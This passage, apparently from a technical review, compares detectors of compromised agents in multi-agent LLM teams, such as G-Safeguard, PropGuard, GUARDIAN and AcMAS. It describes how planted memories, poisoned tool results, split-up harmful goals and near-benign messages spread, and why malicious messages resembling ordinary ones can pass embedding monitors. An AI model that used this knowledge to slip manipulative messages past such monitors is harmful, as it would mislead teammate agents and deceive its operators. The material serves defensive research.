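The simulated attacks are a crude substitute for real ones. Real attacks probably shift embeddings in a few consistent directions, such as towards commands or requests for private data, but the noise used to simulate them has no preferred direction. The network may therefore learn to detect unusual text rather than malicious text.

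In use, an agent's anomaly score is its average similarity to the whole team, with the sign reversed:

*s*ᵢ = −(1/*N*) Σ sim(**z**ᵢ, **z**ⱼ)

This works only while most agents are honest. Suppose three of eight agents push a false claim, and similarity is 1 between agents who agree and 0 between those who disagree. Each honest agent scores −5/8 and each attacker −3/8, so the attackers correctly have the highest scores. If the attackers persuade two of the others, five agents support the false claim. The three that still give the right answer now score −3/8, and the system would cut them off first.

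Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on four layouts and three kinds of attack and report that it generalises better than methods trained on labelled attacks. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, however, G-Safeguard, which is trained on labelled attacks, had a higher AUC than BlindGuard throughout. The two findings are compatible if Pan and colleagues tested attacks similar to those in G-Safeguard's training data. An operator with good examples of the expected attacks should probably train on them, while one without any will generally have to train on ordinary traffic.

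### INFA-Guard: attacking and infected agents

An honest agent that accepts a false claim will usually repeat it, so removing the original attacker is not enough once the claim has begun to spread. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) call an agent infected if it is not under the attacker's direct control, answered correctly at the start, and now gives the answer the attacker wants. They let attackers act for one round, then compared defending against the attackers alone with defending against infected agents as well. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher for planted memories and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defence covered only the attackers.

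INFA-Guard extends G-Safeguard's graph in two ways. First, it represents each agent by its latest embedding, the change since the previous round, and the average over all rounds. The change is useful because an infected agent changes its position during the conversation, while an attacker may argue for the same answer throughout. Second, the network outputs separate probabilities that an agent is an attacker and that it is infected.

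An agent can become infected only through a message, so an infected agent should have a compromised neighbour. The training loss includes a penalty for predictions that violate this:

*P*ᵢ(infected) · (1 − max *P*ⱼ(attacker))² · (1 − max *P*ⱼ(infected))²

Both maxima run over the agent's neighbours. If an agent has an infection probability of 0.8 and all of its neighbours look honest, with probabilities of 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbour instead has an attacker probability of 0.9, the penalty drops below 0.01.

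The system replaces each attacker with a copy of an agent that seems honest, and a language model removes the malicious content from the replies of infected agents. No agent loses a connection, so the team can keep working together.

In randomly connected teams of GPT-4o-mini agents, INFA-Guard had a lower attack success rate than G-Safeguard in four of five settings and tied with it on arithmetic. On common-sense questions, the attack succeeded on 59.3% of agents without a defence, 31.7% with G-Safeguard and 23.3% with INFA-Guard. For tool attacks, the rates were 67.5%, 13.1% and 2.1%, respectively. These figures measure the combined effect of detecting infected agents and repairing them, so they do not show how much each contributes to the gain.

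### PropGuard: finding the source of a claim

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces harmful content back to where it entered. Its graph has one node for each agent in each round, so eight agents and three rounds give 24 nodes. Edges connect each agent to itself in the next round and to the agents that use its message in that round.

A graph neural network first gives each node a risk score based only on the agent's response. The three nodes with the highest scores become starting points for an inspector, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The inspector also has access to the messages each agent received, its memory and its tool results. At each step, it adds a neighbouring node to the suspicious set or stops. Training rewards it for matching the contaminated nodes and applies a small penalty for each node it adds.

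A second language model then classifies each collected node as harmful or not and attributes the problem to a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself. PropGuard treats the earliest harmful nodes as the sources, repairs them and reruns everything that depended on them.

In one worked case, eight agents answer a multiple-choice question about a logical fallacy. Three of them are attackers that argue for the wrong option. The initial vote is five to three for the right answer. After one round of discussion it is seven to one for the wrong answer, and after two rounds it is unanimous. The risk scores change as follows:

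| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five honest agents | 0.00 | 0.19 to 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.93 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a system that checked only after the second round would flag all eight agents. The high scores were accurate even for the honest agents' messages, because these agents were by then repeating the wrong answer. To find who introduced that answer, the system also needs the scores from the start of the discussion, when only the attackers scored high. PropGuard repaired the three attackers' nodes and reran the discussion, and all eight agents chose the right answer.

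A second case is more troubling because the honest agents' scores overtook those of the attackers. The three attackers had false records in their memory about whether light fixtures are a fixed asset. At the start, all eight agents scored close to zero. After two rounds, the attackers scored 0.82 to 0.84, while four of the five honest agents scored 0.97 to just under 1.00. The two highest scores belonged to honest agents that still gave the right answer, so they were false alarms about the messages as well as the agents. The inspector's three starting points were all honest agents.

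PropGuard still found the three attackers, but it also wrongly treated one honest agent as a source. The inspector had to collect 20 of the 24 nodes, so the search hardly narrowed the problem, and the result depended on language models reading the content. Yan and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often the scores mislead. They do show that an operator should not remove an agent just because it has the highest score. Withholding a single harmful message is easier to justify because it does not depend on who started the claim.

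Yan and colleagues also compared PropGuard with other defences on randomly connected teams. One of these defences, Qwen3Guard, assesses content locally, without a graph. The table shows what share of attacks on individual agents succeeded.

| Defence | Wrong answers to common-sense questions | Tool attacks | Planted memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 25.3% | 19.7% | 22.0% |
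| G-Safeguard | 27.3% | 25.3% | 18.3% |
| INFA-Guard | 28.7% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| PropGuard | 18.3% | 7.3% | 7.7% |

PropGuard did best in every column, but using a graph did not guarantee a better result. Qwen3Guard did slightly better than G-Safeguard in the first two columns and worse in the third. INFA-Guard led G-Safeguard by 8 points on common-sense questions in the test by Zhou and colleagues, but that lead disappeared here. The task-level results are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks per setting, so gaps of a few points mean little.

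Much of PropGuard's advantage seems to come from the extra evidence it uses. When it could not access messages, memory and tool results, attack success rose from 7.7% to 25.7% for planted memories and from 7.3% to 23.0% for tool attacks. The share of tasks successfully defended against tool attacks also fell, from 96.7% to 86.7%, when Yan and colleagues cut connections instead of repairing the source.

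### GRAD: harm spread over several steps

GRAD applies the same idea to the steps of an agent's work. Each node is an operation, such as reading a file or calling a tool. Edges connect operations that are consecutive or may otherwise be related, such as writing a record to memory and reading it later. A node's input includes up to 512 characters of text, the operation's permissions, its position in the sequence, and a few keyword indicators. After three rounds of message passing, the network combines all nodes into one score for the whole sequence.

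Song and colleagues trained versions on only the text or only the structure, which here includes permissions and positions. The table shows AUCs as percentages.

| Test data | Text only | Structure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals split into ordinary-looking steps | 86.8 | 86.4 | 97.2 |
| Poisoned tool content | 79.9 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| Risky tool use over several turns | 82.9 | 86.1 | 86.6 |

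When harm is spread over several steps, combining text and structure raises the AUC by more than 10 points over either alone. For poisoned tool content, text alone does slightly better than the combination, though the confidence intervals for the difference include zero. This makes sense because a malicious instruction in a tool result is visible in the text, and structure mostly adds inputs that the model has to learn to ignore.

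The text-only version is a small character-level network trained for this task, so the figures may differ for a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. The data also record agents' operations rather than messages between them.

The results are better evidence for using the history than for using a graph. In a stricter test on the split-up goals, Song and colleagues cut each attack off at the harmful action and added a model that processes the steps in order without a graph. The text-only model had an AUC of 86.4, the ordered model 91.7 and GRAD 97.0. A rule that used only sequence length reached 77.7, so length is a sizeable shortcut in these data. On 47 newly generated cases, however, GRAD's AUC was 6 points lower than the ordered model's.

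The false positive rate at a given threshold also changed between datasets, as it does for classifiers of single messages. In detecting risky tool use over several turns, thresholds that flagged 0.4% of harmless sequences in the development data flagged 58% in the test data.

### When context is worth the cost

Computing time is a minor problem compared with collecting labelled whole conversations and losing useful work when the system blocks something harmless. GRAD's network took about 8 milliseconds per decision, not counting the time to build the graph, while a language model that judged the accumulated history took about 600 milliseconds.

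Song and colleagues measured the lost work by running agents in simulated environments. They used 20 attacked runs and 20 ordinary runs per defence and model. GRAD and the language-model monitor could each block an action and make the agent plan again.

| Agent model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | None | 35% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Language-model monitor | 0% | 50% |
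| DeepSeek Flash | GRAD | 0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 30% | 90% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Language-model monitor | 0% | 50% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | GRAD | 10% | 40% |

Let *q* be the share of runs that are attacked and *H* the harm of a successful attack, measured in completed tasks. If a defence prevents a share *a* of attacks and loses a share *d* of ordinary tasks, it is worthwhile when

*q* · *a* · *H* > (1 − *q*) · *d*

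This leaves out the smaller effect on legitimate tasks during an attack. With DeepSeek Flash, GRAD has *a* = 0.35 and *d* = 0.25. If one run in a thousand is attacked, a successful attack must be about 710 times as bad as a lost task to justify using GRAD, and about 1,400 times as bad to justify using the monitor. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the order is reversed, with about 2,500 for GRAD and 1,300 for the monitor. These estimates are rough because there were only twenty runs per cell, but they suggest that checking every action this way makes sense only where an attack could do serious damage or attacks are common.

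The benefit also depends on how the agents are connected. On common-sense questions, G-Safeguard lowered the share of compromised agents by an average of 18 percentage points in chains and trees and 25 in star and random layouts, where false claims can spread more widely. The benefit is smaller for a team in which one agent reports to another without debate.

To save money, an operator could score every message by its text and check the context only before an action that could cause harm. In the travel team, the system would check the full history before the payment agent charges the card or an agent sends personal data outside the team. Checking the context only after the linear classifier flags a message, as in two-stage screening, would miss attacks made up of ordinary messages, because none of them would trigger the second check.

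## Malicious messages that resemble ordinary ones

A detector that uses the message graph still starts from embeddings of the agents' messages, so the graph helps little when a malicious message has nearly the same embedding as a harmless one. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang and colleagues call attacks with such messages near-benign. They prove that a detector with a smooth score must accept everything in some region around the harmless messages. They then test whether malicious messages that stay close to ordinary ones can change a group's answer.

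### The acceptance region

In their paper, a high score means harmless, and the detector accepts any message that scores zero or more. The theorem has two premises:

- The score *s* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, so |*s*(**u**) − *s*(**v**)| ≤ *L* · ‖**u** − **v**‖ for any two embeddings.
- Every harmless message scores at least *g*, where *g* is a positive margin.

It concludes that the detector accepts every embedding within a distance of *g*/*L* from a harmless one.

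To prove this, take any embedding **h** and any harmless embedding **h**₀. By the first premise, *s*(**h**) is at least *s*(**h**₀) − *L* · ‖**h** − **h**₀‖. By the second, *s*(**h**₀) is at least *g*. Therefore

*s*(**h**) ≥ *g* − *L* · ‖**h** − **h**₀‖

If the distance is at most *g*/*L*, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the detector accepts **h**. The paper uses the distance to the whole set of possible harmless embeddings. That set may have no closest point, but it always contains points at almost exactly that distance, so the same inequality follows.

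For the linear head, harmless messages have low logits, so *s* = −*z*. As in the bound on rewording, the logit changes by at most ‖**w**‖ per unit of distance, so *L* = ‖**w**‖. Suppose the weight vector has length 12, the threshold is 0.5, and every harmless message has a logit of −3 or less, which is a score below 0.05. The radius is then 3/12 = 0.25. For embeddings of length 1, this corresponds to a cosine similarity of

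1 − 0.25²/2 ≈ 0.97

If a request for bank statements has a similarity of 0.98 to some harmless message, the system is certain to deliver it.

Lowering the threshold shrinks the region. At a threshold of 0.12 (a logit of −2), the margin is 1 and the radius is 0.08, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.997. A lower threshold also raises the risk of false alarms on harmless messages that differ from those in the logs.

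Zhang and colleagues argue that training on obvious attacks makes the region the classifier accepts unnecessarily large. If the malicious training messages are far from the harmless ones, many boundaries separate the two groups, and training on cross-entropy can leave a wide margin. For example, if the boundary lies 0.4 from the nearest training message on either side, the classifier accepts every message within 0.4 of a harmless training message, which includes any message whose similarity to it is above 0.92. Malicious training messages that lie closer to the harmless ones force the boundary to move toward the harmless ones.

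### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is correct, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the premises. A score that starts well above zero and changes slowly must stay above zero for some distance, and this is true of every smooth detector, including excellent ones. If all messages that could do harm lay further than *g*/*L* from the harmless ones, the region would cause no missed attacks. The theorem does not show that effective malicious messages exist inside the region, so the evidence for that must come from the experiments.

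The second premise is also strict, because it requires a positive margin for every harmless message, and real classifiers flag some of them. But the proof also works for each harmless message separately. With a weight vector of length 12, a harmless message with a logit of −3 has a radius of 0.25 regardless of how other messages score, and one with a score of 0.20 has a radius of about 0.12.

A linear head also classifies more embeddings as harmless than the radius suggests. These include every embedding on the harmless side of its boundary, even those far from any ordinary message. A shift in a random direction barely changes the logit, so an embedding could usually move much further than the radius and still be classified as harmless.

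To connect the theorem with real messages, Zhang and colleagues define a separation rate, Sep(*c*), as the share of malicious messages whose embeddings lie at least *c* away from every harmless one. By the theorem,

share of attacks missed ≥ 1 − Sep(*g*/*L*)

If 30% of malicious messages lie within 0.25 of a harmless one, the example classifier misses at least 30% of attacks. But the paper reports average distances, not the share of malicious messages that are this close to a harmless one, and it does not measure *L* or *g* for the defences it tests. The theorem therefore cannot predict the failures in the experiments.

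An operator with a linear head can measure all of these quantities. They can compute *L* from the weights, get the margins of logged harmless messages from their logits, and search the stored embeddings for the harmless message nearest to each labelled attack. The classifier will miss any attack within that message's radius, and only changing the head, threshold or encoder can prevent this.

### GUARDIAN

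The experiments test two defences, G-Safeguard, which trains a graph network on labelled attacks, and GUARDIAN, which needs no labels. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, represent a conversation as a graph with one node for each agent in each round. The language model BERT embeds what the agent wrote. A graph network condenses each round, and a transformer combines the rounds. One decoder then tries to reconstruct each agent's embedding from the condensed version, and another tries to reconstruct the connections. The loss for the embeddings is

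(1/*N*) Σ ‖**x**ᵢ − **x̂**ᵢ‖²

where **x**ᵢ is the embedding of agent *i* and **x̂**ᵢ its reconstruction. An agent that the network reconstructs badly gets a high anomaly score. GUARDIAN removes the highest-scoring agent after each round and continues training on the conversation without it.

The GUARDIAN paper tested its method on four agents answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, while an attacker controlled one of the agents. With GPT-4o, GUARDIAN raised accuracy from 70.2% to 81.5%. DyLAN, an agent framework without a dedicated defence, reached 80.1%, which means much of that gain was possible without detecting anomalies. In tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, between 8% and 31% of the agents that GUARDIAN removed had given correct answers.

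GUARDIAN compares agents with one another instead of applying a fixed threshold, so the acceptance theorem does not directly cover it. If another agent looks more unusual than the malicious one in a given round, GUARDIAN removes the other agent and the malicious one stays. A near-benign message can therefore do harm both by staying in the conversation and by causing the removal of an honest participant.

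### Accuracy under near-benign messages

Zhang and colleagues ran debates on MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and BBH (harder problems requiring logical reasoning). Some of the agents were compromised and steered the group towards a chosen wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of group answers that were correct. The last three columns average over three kinds of near-benign message.

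| Model | Task | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, G-Safeguard | Attack, GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 65.0 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 87.2 | 58.6 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BBH | 67.0 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU | 79.0 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 91.2 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | BBH | 88.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 80.3 |
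| GPT-4o-mini | MMLU | 76.4 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 93.2 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | BBH | 73.0 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 57.7 |

GUARDIAN did worse than no defence in seven of the nine settings. On BBH with Llama, both defences were much worse than none, which suggests that they often removed honest agents. Both embedding defences helped on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, where the attack lowered accuracy by 10.6 points. G-Safeguard recovered 8.7 of those points and GUARDIAN recovered 6.5. G-Safeguard helped on GSM8K with all three models, perhaps because a wrong calculation changes the text more than a wrong choice among four options does.

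On MMLU, again with Llama, the difference between obvious attacks and near-benign messages is also less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. Obvious attacks lowered accuracy to 21.4% without a defence and 42.4% with G-Safeguard. Near-benign messages lowered it to 38.8% and 39.3%. G-Safeguard's benefit therefore fell from 21 points to 0.5, but mainly because near-benign messages did less damage when there was no defence. With G-Safeguard in place, switching from obvious attacks to near-benign messages would have lowered accuracy by only about 3 more points. The near-benign figures are averages over three kinds of message. G-Safeguard raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points for two of them and lowered it by 9 for the third.

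None of the comparisons includes a version of G-Safeguard retrained on near-benign messages. The results therefore show that detectors built for obvious attacks can fail on near-benign messages, but not that embeddings lack the information to detect such messages. The results also come from debates about questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence of how well detectors would catch a near-benign request for private data.

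Attackers can change a group's answer through their own votes, which a message filter cannot stop, as well as by persuading other agents. *MADBench* (2026) measures the two effects separately. When three of five agents were compromised and gave the same wrong answer, the attack changed the group's answer in 28.3% of cases, but at most 3.26% of the honest agents that had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. A drop in group accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the messages were persuasive.

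### How close the messages were

The measured distances help explain why removing outliers can backfire. The average cosine distance between an honest and a malicious message was 0.236 for obvious attacks and 0.156 to 0.205 for near-benign ones. Honest messages were about 0.11 apart when they supported the same answer and 0.15 to 0.24 apart, depending on the attack, when they supported different answers. Near-benign messages were therefore about as far from honest messages as honest messages supporting different answers were from each other. A system that removes outliers at this distance will also remove honest agents who disagree with the majority and are sometimes right.

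These figures do not show that the messages lay inside the guaranteed region. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine distance of 0.156 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.56, more than twice the radius of the example head. The nearest harmless message may be much closer than the average one, but the paper does not report how close. Many of the missed messages may have been on the accepted side of the boundary but too far from any harmless message for the theorem to apply.

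### Confidence in each token

Zhang and colleagues propose using information that the text does not contain. When a language model writes a message, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the model is at step *t*:

*H*ₜ = −Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) ln *p*ₜ(*v*), with *v* running over all tokens

If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If four tokens are equally likely, it is 1.39. The uncertainty of the whole message is the average of its *k* largest entropies:

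*U* = (*H*₍₁₎ + *H*₍₂₎ + … + *H*₍ₖ₎) / *k*

Here *H*₍₁₎ is the largest entropy in the message, *H*₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. For a message of five tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.3, 1.4, 0.2 and 1.0, and *k* = 2, *U* is 1.2, the mean of 1.4 and 1.0. Averaging all five would give 0.6, because the three low-entropy tokens would dilute the other two, much as harmless sentences dilute a malicious one in an embedding. The confidence score *C* can be any decreasing function of *U*. With *C* = exp(−*U*), this message has a confidence of 0.30.

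The system can withhold messages whose confidence score *C* is below a threshold, or attach the score to each message and instruct the receiver to give uncertain messages less weight. The method needs no training or labelled attacks, but the operator has to choose the threshold.

The confidence-guided defence relies on earlier findings that models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. A compromised agent that argues for an answer its model would not otherwise choose may be less certain about some of its tokens. The defence raised accuracy under near-benign messages in all nine settings, by 5.6 to 19.1 points and by 11 on average. On MMLU with Llama, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 52.7%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to the attack. The advantage over embeddings is small where embeddings already worked. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, for example, the defence reached 90.5% and G-Safeguard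 reached 89.3%.

It also did little harm to accuracy when no attacker was present, with changes from −2 to +7 points. The largest rise was on BBH with GPT-4o-mini, where G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN also raised accuracy by at least 5 points. Either the undefended run scored low by chance, or withholding some messages improves these debates in general. If withholding messages does help in general, part of the gain under attack may come from filtering out honest agents' mistakes.

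### How the signals decay over rounds

Both signals weaken as the conversation continues. The table shows how well each one identified malicious agents whose messages were nearly benign. The figures appear to be AUCs, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Round | Embedding, nothing withheld | Confidence, nothing withheld | Embedding, uncertain messages withheld | Confidence, uncertain messages withheld |
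|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The embedding detected obvious attacks slightly better than confidence did in every round, and it still scored 0.90 in the third. It detected near-benign messages poorly from the start and was useless on them by the third round.

The likely cause is that honest agents start repeating the attacker's claims, as in the PropGuard example. Suppose the honest agents' embeddings move 30% of the way towards the malicious message's embedding each round, while the malicious message stays the same. The distance between them falls to 70% of its original value after one round and 49% after two. With a linear head, the gap between their logits shrinks by the same factor. Changing the threshold can't restore that gap, so the classifier is most likely to catch a false claim when it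 first appears.

Withholding uncertain messages slowed the decay in confidence because fewer malicious messages reached the honest agents. Confidence fell only from 0.84 to 0.75. This is good evidence for acting in the first round instead of waiting to collect more of the conversation.

The number of connections also matters. Zhang and colleagues recorded the first round in which the AUC fell below a set level, and the share of questions on which the group finally chose the attacker's answer.

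| Connections between agents | First round with a weak signal | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 18% |
| Star | 2 | 22% |
| Random, 10% of possible connections | 3 | 16% |
| Random, 50% | 2 | 28% |
| Random, 90% | 1 | 41% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 1 | 48% |

Attack success tripled from the sparsest network to the fully connected one. Faster decay of the signal may explain only part of the increase. Each honest agent in a dense network also receives more malicious messages, so attacks would probably succeed more often even if the signal lasted equally long. An operator can reduce the risk by connecting only the agents that need to communicate. In the travel team, for example, the flight agent has no obvious reason to write to the payment agent directly.

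### When confidence misleads or is unavailable

Other work supports a link between uncertainty and wrong answers in debates. *The Value of Variance* (2026) made one debater malicious and compared the uncertainty of right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, average uncertainty differed by 2.24 to 3.53 standard deviations, depending on the measure. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, these differences would correspond to an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99. The largest difference came from a measure that also counts disagreement between agents. But these figures measure how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones, which is an easier task than identifying the malicious agent.

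The signal also depends on an agent's role. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied debates without an attacker, in which one agent argued that a written answer deserved a certain score and another criticised the argument. Token probabilities detected serious reasoning failures with an AUC of 0.80 for the first agent, but only 0.63 for the critic. A malicious agent in the critic's role might therefore be harder to detect. Confidence scales can also differ between models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a debate method that rescales agents' stated confidence before using it to weight their votes. A team whose agents run on different models would probably need a separate threshold for each model.

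Low confidence can also be a sign that an agent is a victim rather than an attacker. *DREAM* (2026) reports that an agent's uncertainty rises when other agents pressure it to abandon an answer it based on an image. *DREAM* uses this rise to find such agents and restore their most confident earlier answer, whereas a simple filter would only silence them. It also notes that filtering by uncertainty can reduce the diversity of a group's answers. In the travel team, an honest hotel agent should be able to say that it is unsure whether a room is still free.

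A model may also be confident when it produces a malicious message. If someone plants a false record in the flight agent's memory, the agent can rely on it to report that a hotel has closed, and its token probabilities may look normal. A request for bank statements contains no factual claim for the model to be unsure about. The experiments with near-benign messages covered only wrong answers to questions, so it is unknown whether confidence helps detect such requests.

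The biggest practical limit is access to the probabilities. They depend on the sender's model, its instructions and everything it has read, so the receiver cannot recover them from the text. Open models provide them, and some paid services return them, as happened with GPT-4o-mini in these tests. *MAS-Guard* (2026) notes that real systems may include third-party agents that expose only requests and responses. The operator cannot compute confidence for those agents, although they may be the ones it has most reason to check. The operator's own software also has to read the probabilities, because a compromised agent that reported its own confidence could lie about it.

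Where the probabilities are available, the operator could add *U* to the linear head as one more input:

*z* = **w** · **e** + *v* · *U* + *b*

Adding *U* to the classifier requires only one extra weight, *v*. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining text and confidence signals but did not test this. The acceptance theorem would still hold if its distances included the difference in *U*, so malicious messages that resemble harmless ones in both text and confidence would still pass.

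### A separate test with milder results

No replication of these experiments appears to have been published. The closest independent evidence is in *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which also tested malicious messages that resemble ordinary ones. On common-sense questions, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time without a defence, 25% with BlindGuard and 19% with G-Safeguard. G-Safeguard had an AUC of 0.94, far above the 0.60 for the embedding signal in the first round of the original experiments. The messages in *When Agents Go Rogue* may have differed more from ordinary ones, or G-Safeguard's training data may have suited them better. Either way, a detector can recognise a malicious message from its embedding even when the message looks ordinary.

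However, G-Safeguard's results varied widely between runs, with a mean F1 score of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.33. It also flagged 20% of honest agents. When the agents worked at their own pace instead of in shared rounds, its AUC fell to 0.71 and it flagged 45% of honest agents. A classifier that scores one message at a time does not depend on rounds, so it should avoid this problem.

Xu and colleagues propose a detector called AcMAS, which uses the sender's hidden states instead of its text. It takes the final-layer hidden state **h** at the last token the agent writes, scales it to length 1, and compares it with **m**, the average of such vectors from runs without an attack:

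δ = 1 − **h** · **m**

AcMAS flags an agent if δ exceeds 0.12. On the same common-sense questions, it had an F1 score of 0.95 and flagged 4% of honest agents. AcMAS then shifts the flagged agent's hidden state towards **m** and regenerates the reply, which reduced attack success to 2%. About 50 harmless runs were enough to compute a good average, and detection took a few milliseconds per response. Like other methods that use hidden states, AcMAS usually cannot check agents rented through a commercial service.

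AcMAS also has an acceptance region. For hidden states of length 1, δ changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, because **m** has length at most 1. If every honest agent had a δ of at most 0.05, AcMAS would accept any hidden state within 0.07 of an honest one. An attacker would find a model's hidden states harder to control than its text, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that gradually shift those states remain an open problem.
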